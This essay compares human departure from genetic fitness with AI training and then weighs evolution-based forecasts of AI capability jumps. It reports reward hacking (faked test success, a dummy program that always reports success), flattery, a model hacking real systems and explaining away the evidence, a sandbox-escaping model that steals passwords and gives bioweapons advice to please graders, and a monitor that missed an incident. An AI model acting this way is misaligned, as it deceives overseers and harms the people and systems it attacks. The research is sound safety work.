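A more careful description of the outcome, which both sides can accept, is that people have desires that led their ancestors to reproduce, and they still satisfy those desires in circumstances where doing so produces few descendants. This outcome includes both what people want and how they behave, and a cause that strongly affects one may have little effect on the other.

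### Desires that stood in for fitness

Researchers most often cite the selection of proxies as the cause. A proxy is something that correlates with what a process selects or rewards, and that an agent may come to want for its own sake. Sweetness was a good proxy for useful calories when the sweetest food around was ripe fruit.

Cosmides and Tooby (1987) argue in *From Evolution to Behavior* that natural selection can't select behaviour directly, only mechanisms, such as hunger, that produce behaviour in response to information. No animal can perceive its own fitness, so the mechanisms have to respond to things it can perceive. They also argue that a brain with the single rule "maximize your offspring" could not work. Symons compares such a brain to a chess program that contains only the instruction "win".

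The psychologist Donald Campbell called such internal stand-ins vicarious selectors. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives the example of an animal that dislikes bitterness and so spits out a bitter, poisonous berry instead of being eliminated by natural selection. The same sense of taste can lead the animal to eat a poisonous fruit that is sweet.

If people follow proxies for fitness, they should keep following them when the proxies stop promoting it. *The Past Explains the Present* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) gives the example of inbreeding avoidance. Inbreeding harms offspring, and for most of human history the children who grew up together were usually relatives. Humans seem to have evolved a mechanism that reduces sexual interest in anyone they knew closely in their first years. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups from infancy, and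 those children later showed little sexual interest in each other, even though there was no risk of inbreeding.

The proxy explanation predicts which people will avoid each other and why, so the kibbutz is much better evidence than the general observation that people don't maximize fitness. Someone determined to defend fitness maximizing could still invent an advantage to this avoidance, such as that strangers are easier to deceive.

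Tobacco is another example. Symons reports that among the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, about half the men and a third of the women smoked. One researcher knew Efe who walked four and a half hours to a village, worked for two hours and walked back, for enough tobacco and cannabis to last 12 hours. Men who smoked tended to own less, and men who owned less had more trouble finding wives. Smoking damaged their health and their prospects of having children, but it acted on brain mechanisms that evolved for other purposes.

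Status may be the proxy that matters most for family size. In many earlier societies, people who gained status had more surviving children. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* describes a suggestion that this left people with a psychology that ties status to reproductive success, which now leads them to invest heavily in a few children. The reversed link between wealth and fertility would be expected if people kept seeking status after it stopped bringing them larger families.

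To apply the removal test, we can imagine people who wanted above all to have as many descendants as possible, and who treated food, sex and status only as means to that end. They would aim at something very close to fitness, and would have little use for contraception except to space births. So the selection of proxies seems necessary for both parts of the outcome. It is also nearly sufficient for what people want, but that is almost true by definition, because wanting proxies for their own sake means wanting something other than fitness. The harder question is why selection left people wanting proxies for their own sake.

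### Ancestors who had no concept of fitness

One explanation is that prehistoric people had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not want to maximize it. They could care about their children or the strength of their family, but not about a total of reproductive success weighted by relatedness. Hamilton published the mathematics for that in 1964. Selection could not favour a gene for valuing the concept when nobody had it.

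If ancestral humans had understood fitness, selection might have favoured those who cared about it. It might equally have left human motives unchanged, because hunger and affection work faster than calculation. Cannell suspects that a mind built only to pursue fitness explicitly would have been a poor design. Our ancestors' ignorance of fitness therefore plausibly helped shape what people want, but it's hard to show that it was necessary. Learning the concept now is not enough to change what people want, since biologists who understand Hamilton's rule have not adopted fitness as a goal.

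The lack of a concept of genetic fitness explains even less about small families. Prehistoric people knew what children and grandchildren were, so selection could have given them an overriding desire for as many surviving grandchildren as possible. That desire would have been close enough to a desire for fitness to prevent most of the modern shortfall.

### A genome that cannot write in what people learn

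Selection acts on genes, while people learn most of their specific goals during their lives. Pope emphasizes that what an animal has learned is lost when it dies, and that differences in reproduction only slightly change the balance of inherited traits in the next generation. A gene can only make a person more likely to learn to value something like "my grandchildren" or "a career in law", because it cannot contain a learned concept.

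Some critics of the argument from evolution think this and the missing concept fully explain why humans do not maximize genetic fitness. They compare evolution to someone who must land a plane at a particular airport by shaping the plane's body before take-off, without knowing where the airport is.

The kibbutz is an example of this limitation. The genome apparently couldn't encode a list of a person's siblings, so it encoded a rule that identified them by who grew up together. In the kibbutz, unrelated children grew up together, and the rule misidentified them as siblings.

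But animals that learn very little have the same problem. Cosmides and Tooby describe newly hatched herring gulls, which peck at the red dot on a parent's beak to get food. The genome specifies this response, yet an experimenter could trigger it with a red dot on a stick, because the response follows a cue that only usually leads to food.

If selection had acted directly on the contents of human brains, it would have kept any set of desires that led to enough surviving children under the conditions of the time. Many mixtures of proxies would have met that standard, so people would probably want something other than fitness even without the limits of the genome. Those limits may well be necessary, however, for the variety of what people want, from religious devotion to stamp collecting, because learning can attach the same inherited rewards to very different things. Someone who believes that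 direct selection would eventually have produced a pure desire for descendants will give the genome's limits a larger role.

### Surroundings that changed too fast

Cosmides and Tooby say that humans have spent more than 99 percent of their evolutionary history as hunter-gatherers, so our psychological mechanisms should be suited to that life and not necessarily to an industrial one. They give the example that our ability to walk doesn't help us once somebody has chased us off a cliff.

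Selection can correct a misleading proxy, but only over many generations. Two hundred years is about eight human generations. If a desire for large families is partly heritable, people who have it will leave more descendants, and the average desire may rise. So far, economic and social conditions have changed much faster than selection acts.

People would still want food, sex and status for their own sake if their surroundings had stayed as they were 20,000 years ago, so rapid environmental change is not needed to explain these desires. It does seem necessary to explain why people's behaviour now falls so far short of maximizing genetic fitness, because selection had fitted the desires to the earlier conditions reasonably well.

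The change also has to separate a proxy from reproduction. Farming was a drastic change too, but the population grew enormously after it. Modern contraception separates sexual desire from reproduction, but it can't fully explain smaller families, because family sizes in Europe were falling well before the contraceptive pill went on sale in 1960. Paid work and long schooling may also have separated status from reproduction, by making it harder to gain status while having children early or having many of them.

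### Norms that favour small families

People also learn from each other how many children to have. Colleran reviews several ways this could lower fertility. People tend to imitate those with prestige, who may have had few children to get or keep their positions. Many people now live far from their relatives, who in the past would have encouraged them to have children. Once small families are common, people who prefer to conform will have small families too.

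The spread of small families through societies with such different economies suggests that ideas played some part. But schooling, wages and mass communication often arrived at about the same time as the new norms, so their effects are hard to separate. Economic explanations also fit much of the evidence. In a market economy, education improves a child's prospects, and parents who pay for it can afford fewer children. Colleran thinks the causes that started the decline in fertility may differ from those that spread it and those that kept fertility low afterwards.

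Even without imitation, fertility would probably have fallen somewhat, because many couples would still have faced the cost of raising and educating children, but the decline might have been slower or less widespread. Low-fertility norms therefore seem to have contributed to the decline. They are not sufficient to explain it, because people will follow a norm of stopping at two children only if they don't want descendants above everything else. Culture can also raise fertility, as in communities whose religion encourages large families.

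### How the drivers combine

The table gives the most likely role of each driver in the two parts of the outcome. These judgements are based on thought experiments and a few suggestive cases, and the entries for the concept and the genome are the least certain.

| Driver | People want things other than fitness | People have far fewer children than they could |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of proxies | Necessary and nearly sufficient | Necessary, not sufficient |
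| No concept of fitness | Contributory | Minor |
| Genome cannot write in learned goals | Contributory | Contributory |
| Surroundings that changed faster than selection | Not needed | Probably necessary, not sufficient |
| Low-fertility norms | Not needed | Contributory |

Proxies and rapid change are together probably enough to cause a large shortfall in fitness, as long as the change separates the proxies from reproduction. The norms and the cost of raising children then affect how large the shortfall is and how soon it appears. To find out whether AI training has the same causes, one therefore has to decide which part of the human outcome one is predicting.

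This explanation also covers why some human desires still serve fitness. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting. They don't, because the taste for fat and sugar evolved when both were scarce. But that taste still helps a hungry person avoid starvation by eating a cheeseburger. Fear of heights still keeps people away from cliff edges, which are as dangerous as they ever were. Parents who love their children still protect and feed them, which helps the children survive, even if the parents have two children when they could have had six.

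## Whether the same causes operate in AI training

If AI follows the human pattern, a system will acquire aims that scored well in training and keep pursuing them where they no longer give its developers what they wanted. Evolution supports this prediction only if AI training has causes similar to those that led people away from genetic fitness. The main ones were that evolution selected for proxies of fitness and that people's surroundings changed quickly.

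### What the argument claims

The standard vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for settings of a neural network that score well. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, for example if it compares plans and chooses the best. An image classifier's purpose is to make few errors, but it generally doesn't search for anything itself. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and a network that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer. Inner alignment is the problem of giving the mesa-optimizer the right objective. In the comparison with evolution, natural selection is the base optimizer and a human being is the mesa-optimizer.

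This shows only that training for a criterion need not produce a system that wants it. Nate Soares makes the stronger claim that AI systems will care about odd correlates of the training signal, which he and Eliezer Yudkowsky defended in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, one of the book's online supplements, explains the claim with squirrels. A squirrel would need a sophisticated brain to store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring. Squirrels had to get through the winter long before they could have evolved such a brain, so selection favoured a simple urge to hoard.

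Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training likewise strengthens whatever most easily improves the score. They give flattery as an example. Training often rewarded chatbots for flattering users, and some chatbots now flatter people who are losing touch with reality. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much more capable system to pursue something that would seem pointless to us, with human extinction as a side effect.

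### Two stages of training

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Gradient descent calculates how a slight change to each of the model's billions of parameters would have changed each prediction, then adjusts them all a little. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and gradient descent makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests or another model trained to imitate people's ratings.

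AI training involves two standards, what developers intend and what the grader rewards, and the grader measures the first imperfectly. Evolution had only fitness, because nobody intended anything by natural selection. A model could therefore go wrong by pursuing something other than reward, as people pursue things other than fitness. It could also go wrong by pursuing reward itself, like the rare person who cares above all about spreading their genes. A model that cheats to raise its score may therefore be dangerous without necessarily repeating the human outcome.

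### Does training reward proxies?

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic experiment from 2022 in which trainers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Both aims earned the same reward throughout training, so the trainers couldn't tell from the score which one the agent had learned. A program for diagnosing pneumonia went wrong in a similar way, by learning to recognize which hospital had taken an X-ray.

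The same problem arises in training language models. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the training data rarely distinguish between doing what helps people and doing what makes them say it helped. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the research institute where Soares and Yudkowsky work, quotes reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. One model planned to report success whenever the input was empty, and added "Let's hack." Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that try to appear successful, and suggests that some training tasks may reward this.

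Critics reply that developers, unlike nature, choose what to reward. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, the analogy with evolution is even reassuring, because it implies that AI systems will tend to do what people selected them for. This is a fair point against the idea that trained systems acquire random aims. But the argument is reassuring only to the extent that graders reward the right things. If graders favoured flattery, developers were partly selecting for flattery, whether or not they meant to.

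The same cause operates in AI training. Developers can remove a particular bad incentive once they find it, but a grader can only score what it can observe, and that will sometimes differ from what its designers want.

### Do models have the concept of what is wanted?

Our ancestors had hunger and affection long before anyone had the concept of genetic fitness. Language models learn a great many concepts first, in pretraining, before reinforcement learning begins to shape what they do with them. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could give an excellent definition of inclusive genetic fitness. It could also list the traits people want in an ideal dog, though no dog's genome contains the concept of an ideal dog. Developers also write documents describing the values they want a model to have,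 and train the model on them.

The critic thinks training can connect such concepts to motives. For example, a model can recognize that a distressed user's belief is irrational and gently say so. The critic accepts that understanding a goal isn't the same as adopting it. A pretrained model can also imitate villains.

A model that understands what its developers want can also understand what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, measured how much this second kind of knowledge affects behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on invented articles and textbooks so that it would treat their contents as fact. One copy learned that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing code, while another authority, such as the developer, prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The researchers then compared how often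 each copy used list comprehensions:

grader gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the other authority does.

If the first copy used list comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Both copies read about list comprehensions, so comparing them helps rule out the simpler explanation that reading about list comprehensions just brings them to mind.

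The researchers tested successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on, but it stayed small when neither authority was the grader. In another test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a forbidden tool that it needed for its task. Whether a late version kept the promise depended heavily on whether it had learned that graders reward honesty or that they reward completing the task. This affected an early version much less.

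The method also gave sensible results on models with known tendencies. When Redwood Research trained the open model GPT-OSS 120B to cheat on tests, the model's average grader gap on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points.

Ignorance of the goal, the cause in the human case, is absent from current language models. This removes one reason to expect them to end up like us, but it makes it easier for them to aim at the grading itself. Reward on the current task is one such aim, but Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* uses "fitness-seekers" for a wider family of systems, including one whose main goal is to be deployed.

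### Does training act on the mind itself?

Natural selection could affect what people want only through the genome. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another of the book's supplements, Yudkowsky and Soares put the genome at about 3 billion DNA bases, or 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network that does the thinking, so it doesn't have to work indirectly by building a learner that might not pick up the right values.

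Pope considers this difference decisive. Pope argues that evolution created learners whose rewards did not include fitness and then left them to learn without supervision, so their near-total failure to care about fitness was predictable. Pope adds that no sane developer would copy this arrangement. Mowshowitz answers that it doesn't matter whether developers create such a learner deliberately, and that supervision helps only if the supervisor can keep up with the learner.

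Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference but draw a more pessimistic conclusion. Looking honest helped our ancestors, and a small genome couldn't contain a full guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes produced people who cared about honesty, which was a simpler solution. A model trained by gradient descent can store a huge number of conversational patterns, so training depends less on that shortcut. This is plausible, but it is a guess about which solutions are simple. It also weakens the analogy with evolution as much as the case for optimism, because if AI training lacks the bottleneck that shaped human values, those values are a poor guide to what it will produce, good or bad.

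The cause has changed, and its original form is mostly absent from AI training, but it could partly return. A model that works for weeks, keeps notes and learns from its mistakes would do some of its learning after gradient descent has stopped. Its parameters would then act something like a genome, and its developers would have less direct control over what it learned.

### Are modern humans a new training run?

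People who argue from evolution often treat the ancestral environment as training and the modern world as deployment. On this view, humans behaved in ways that promoted their genetic fitness until they met conditions they had not evolved for.

Pope objects that modern humans were not trained in the ancestral environment. Each person learns from scratch over a lifetime, so ancient and modern people are separate training runs on different data. Engineers who train two copies of a network from scratch on different data should expect the copies to behave differently, but they can infer little from that difference about how either copy will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

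Mowshowitz replies that Pope's description isn't reassuring. If people's values depend so heavily on the conditions they grow up in, then an AI system's values may depend just as heavily on the details of its training. Developers will keep training new systems on new data with new methods, and each run could produce different values.

Each of them is right about part of the human case. A child's love of ice cream is new learning, as Pope says, but the human taste for sugar is much older than ice cream. The kibbutz children also learned whom to avoid, but under an old rule that misfired in their new surroundings.

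Human evolution is therefore most useful as evidence about what happens when an old system of rewards trains new learners in new conditions. An AI developer does something similar when reusing a grader on harder tasks or on a more capable model, which may find ways to score well that earlier models never found. Evolution is much weaker evidence about how a finished model handles unfamiliar inputs, which is the case people usually have in mind.

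### Learning within a lifetime

Pope thinks human learning is a more informative analogy for AI training than human evolution is. The brain's reward system would correspond to the training signal, and a person's adult values would correspond to what the model learns. In both cases, a network changes through many small adjustments, partly by predicting what comes next and partly by repeating what brought reward. People often come to value what rewarded them, so perhaps models will come to value what their developers reward. There are also billions of people to compare.

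The comparison doesn't clearly favour optimism. One supporter imagines an engineer who designed the human reward system 100,000 years ago to maximize fitness. Each part, such as pain to prevent injury and pleasure from sweet food, would have seemed sensible. The engineer would still have been surprised by astrology, open-world video games and people who take drugs to suppress the hunger they were designed to feel.

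AI training also differs from human learning in important ways. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that a neural network has separate phases of training and use, while a person keeps learning. The critic who prefers selective breeding adds that developers can change what training rewards, but people can't choose what their brains reward. Bullying, cheating and lying can all feel good, and parents have to work against that.

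Breeders have similar control over dogs, and the results are fairly encouraging. Dogs have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and most breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. But dogs bred for companionship might not be safe if they were much smarter than us. The critic imagines that brilliant dogs would replace humans with owners who loved them more.

AI training is more like lifetime learning in how it changes a mind, but more like breeding in who sets the goal. Neither has a good counterpart to a system that can read about its own training and reason about how people will grade it.

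### How far does deployment differ from training?

Models constantly encounter situations that their developers didn't foresee. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All of them happened during pre-release security exercises in which the models had to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

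The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a password or key from one of them to reach a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic's researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable.

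Anthropic's tests before release hadn't predicted anything this serious. They had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no legitimate solution. The driver would lead us to expect this result, since behaviour that looked acceptable in familiar tests became dangerous in an unfamiliar one. But the models were following instructions to attack something, and Anthropic found no sign that they had goals beyond the exercise.

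Developers can correct a model far faster than natural selection can correct a species. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models acted only after writing, correctly in this case, that the situation was simulated, so their lower rate may not carry over to real systems. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment tasks to training reduced the habit of explaining away inconvenient evidence.

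Correction also depends on noticing the problem. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to classify the incident as putting nobody in danger.

The same cause is therefore present, but in a different form. AI systems enter new situations much faster than humans did, but their developers can also respond much faster. Nobody knows whether developers will still be able to respond that fast to systems that can hide their mistakes or act before anyone can intervene.

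### Experiments that rewarded cheating

Researchers can train a model on tasks that reward cheating and compare it with a model trained without them. If training for a flawed criterion gives models bad aims, the effects should appear outside the tasks that rewarded cheating.

The same causes operated in a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Anthropic published in November 2025. The researchers told models about several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the instructions or through invented documents. One trick was to make a program report success and quit before any test had run. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on Anthropic's real coding tasks, where the tricks worked.

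In unrelated tests, models that had learned to cheat also sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims. Three remedies helped: preventing the cheating, giving more varied safety training, and "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable there.

Others have had mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. In the version with invented documents, two Olmo models learned to cheat and two GPT-OSS models didn't. One run of the smaller Olmo model gave these results:

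| Test | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Framing a colleague | 65% |
| Answering questions about alignment | 5.5% |
| Disrupting a monitor | 4% |
| Answering general questions | 2.5% |

The average across all six tests was 12.8 percent, and most of it came from a single test. The low rates mean little on their own, because when Gupta and colleagues trained a different model only on unpopular tastes in art and design, nearly 6 percent of its coherent answers counted as misaligned.

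The invented documents may have contributed to the bad behaviour. In two of the four models, training on these documents about cheating raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not found this increase in its own model. The effect is the closest counterpart in AI to the norms that helped lower human fertility, because a model can pick up attitudes from text about how AI systems behave. Researchers don't yet know how much this matters in ordinary training.

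In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and trained GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on many kinds of coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both models found ways to cheat on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success.

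The cheating spread to some new tasks, but both models scored about zero for misalignment on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except for one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training. Yudelson and Ivanov also tried to cause wider misalignment by telling the model during training that cheating was evil. The model cheated less for a while and then resumed, but still showed no wider misalignment.

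Yudelson and Ivanov's explanation is that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. When the first trick failed on an unfamiliar task, the models often gave up. They acknowledge that longer or better training might have had a stronger effect. The type of model also seems to matter. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models trained on some exploits used new ones more often whether or not anyone asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked.

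The most worrying result comes from Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a large model on 80 of the company's real training environments, all of which they knew it could cheat. In simulated security tests, the trained model, "Hacker-Opus", broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and attacked other companies' systems to get an answer key. It also gave advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The original model never carried out an unauthorized attack in these tests, which is good evidence that the additional training caused the attacks.

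Yet Hacker-Opus appeared aligned when there was no clear grader or no way to gain reward by misbehaving. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. This is partly reassuring, because heavy training on cheating didn't make the model misbehave in every situation. But it also makes testing harder, since ordinary alignment tests barely revealed that anything was wrong.

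These experiments support the view that rewarding the wrong thing can produce harmful behaviour well beyond the training tasks. They give less support to the prediction that models will acquire strange aims unrelated to reward. Unlike humans, Hacker-Opus seems to have acquired an aim very close to what its training rewarded.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia's report on the lectures, *'Sock puppets'* (2026), the worry is that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. There is now strong evidence that models are learning to do this. A takeover would require more than gaming the grading, such as a system that sought reward over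 long periods or tried to seize control of the grading process. Hacker-Opus tampered with its own reward, but only within a single task.

### The verdicts

| Driver in humans | Verdict for AI training | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of proxies | Present | Graders reward what they can measure, including successful cheating |
| No concept of the goal | Absent | Models learn the relevant concepts in pretraining, but also learn about graders |
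| Genome cannot write in learned goals | Changed | Gradient descent adjusts the trained network directly |
| Surroundings that changed faster than selection | Changed | Models meet new situations quickly, but developers can retrain them quickly |
| Norms learned from others | Unknown | Text about AI can affect behaviour, but researchers don't know how much |

The verdict on proxies matters most for predicting what AI systems will want. If it changed to "absent", the argument from evolution would lose the only cause that was necessary for both parts of the human outcome. The evidence makes that change unlikely for present training methods.

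Among the verdicts still in doubt, the one about surroundings would change the conclusion most. In humans, proxies and rapidly changing surroundings were probably enough together to produce a large departure from fitness. AI training already uses proxies. If developers can keep finding and correcting bad behaviour before it does much harm, the human outcome is a poor guide to how AI systems will behave. But if systems begin to change their surroundings faster than developers can correct the systems' behaviour, AI will have both of the causes that mattered most in humans.

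## Two other predictions drawn from evolution

People also use evolution to make two predictions about AI that don't depend on whether humans pursue their genetic fitness. One is that AI systems will suddenly become far more capable, as our ancestors did. The other is that they will become selfish, as many products of natural selection are. The argument about fitness relies mostly on the selection of proxies, which explains neither of these outcomes. Each outcome has its own causes, so each prediction needs to be checked separately.

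### The cultural explanation of human ability

Homo sapiens has existed for hundreds of thousands of years, but farming is only thousands of years old and industry a few centuries old. The design of the human brain changed very little while technology was advancing fastest, so better brains can't be the main reason it advanced so quickly. Pope attributes the speed to culture. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but once people could pass on part of what they had learned, their knowledge accumulated.

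Pope supports this with some arithmetic. Suppose a brain makes two small changes a second and a generation lasts 20 years. One person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion changes per generation, while natural selection adjusts the genome once. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, that still leaves

1,200,000,000 / 10,000 = 120,000

changes for each genetic one, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

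The figure of one in 10,000 is a guess, but even at one in 100 million, culture would make 12 changes for each genetic one. Treating a change in one brain as equal to a round of natural selection across a whole species is more questionable. Pope thinks the brain's changes are probably more valuable, but many of them must record everyday details, such as where someone left their shoes.

Pope argues that AI developers have no comparable reserve of wasted learning. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, rather than letting a model learn for billions of steps, deleting it and making one small change to the design of the next. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together would have used about 11 percent as much as the newest one, so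 reusing all that work perfectly would add only that much.

If this is right, AI development lacks the cause of the human leap, and by Pope's conditional, we should leave evolution out of the forecast.

### Objections from Kulveit and Mowshowitz

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that anyone understands the human leap this well. Other animals also pass on more than genes. Parents teach their young, and beavers leave dams for their descendants. About a tenth of the neurons in parts of a monkey's brain respond both when the monkey does something and when it watches another do the same, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. Monkeys have long had this capacity without developing anything like human technology.

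One commenter replied that these channels are much weaker than speech. A young beaver inherits a dam but not a better way of building one. Pope's argument still holds if the real limit on other species is that they can't keep improving on what earlier generations learned. This is a sensible repair, but it changes the driver, and we would need to know how humans became able to make such improvements.

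Kulveit also suggests that ideas may have begun to spread from brain to brain faster than they died out, which would have started a second evolutionary process that found advantages such as fire and specialized trades. Or our ancestors may have stumbled on something very specific. Kulveit illustrates this with an imaginary world where anyone who repeats a certain string of 128 bits can cast a useful spell. People there could have had enough memory for the spell all along, so the leap would come from finding the right string.

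The evidence on this is poor because human genes have been adapting to culture for perhaps ten thousand generations, so children's talent for absorbing knowledge may be a result of culture rather than what started it.

Kulveit's objection is strong against Pope's claim that evolution is no evidence at all, since that claim requires us to understand the mechanism. But it gives little support to predictions of a sudden leap in AI, because without knowing what started the human leap, we don't know what to look for in AI.

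Mowshowitz's objection works even if Pope is right about culture. Pope accepts that AI progress could speed up suddenly if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own training data. Mowshowitz thinks this is the same mechanism, because humans also found better ways to teach the next generation and produced the material to teach it with. Pope sees the resemblance but expects a smaller jump, since neither process would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Mowshowitz asks why not, if many copies of an AI researcher could work in parallel at high speed.

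They describe the mechanism at different levels of detail. "Each generation improves the training of the next" fits both human culture and AI systems that do research. "A huge amount of learning stopped going to waste" fits humans, but so far there is little sign that it fits AI. The first description is a reason to expect some acceleration, but only the second explains why the human leap was so large. We therefore can't use evolution to estimate how large a leap in AI would be.

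There may be one exception. Kulveit pointed out that GPT-4 did not retain what people taught it from one conversation to the next. If developers found a good way to combine what many copies of a model learn in use, they might release a reserve of the kind Pope thinks is missing.

### What OpenAI's figures show

By late 2026, researchers could look for an acceleration in AI directly. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well the company's models predict text before they go through reinforcement learning. The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Give a model "I really like" and note the probability it assigns to the word that actually comes next, such as "chocolate". Do this for every word or word fragment in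 a text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A lower loss means better predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At these losses, the models typically gave the correct next piece of text probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent.

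The research organization METR fitted a trend to the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This is good evidence that something changed at OpenAI, but much weaker evidence about what changed or how quickly the models' abilities grew.

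Models with similar pretraining loss can differ in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, whose effects pretraining loss doesn't measure, as *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out. A lot of progress before 2026 was therefore not reflected in the slow decline in loss. Two broader capability indices also show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

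The measurements may also have flaws. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small sample of its own code. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how the models split text into pieces. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, doubts that it is.

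Even if the curve is accurate, there is an ordinary explanation for the bend. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of research and a stock of unused computing power within months. On this account, human researchers could have produced the acceleration without much help from AI. The acceleration would also be a small case of what Pope describes in human history, where a bottleneck held back progress until somebody removed it, though the reserve would be two years' work rather than a factor of about a billion.

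Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the computing power used in training, which would help show how much of the improvement came from scale. Even that plot might not separate scale from better methods, because some methods help very little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

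Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Such a burst would be a better test of Mowshowitz's argument, provided people could show that AI systems had made the advances.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

More direct evidence about AI's contribution at Anthropic comes from an 11-week investigation by METR, summarized in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies. They tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration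 to help from AI.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence the researchers found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

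1. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. For better methods alone to double the pace, they have to improve two to three times as fast as before.
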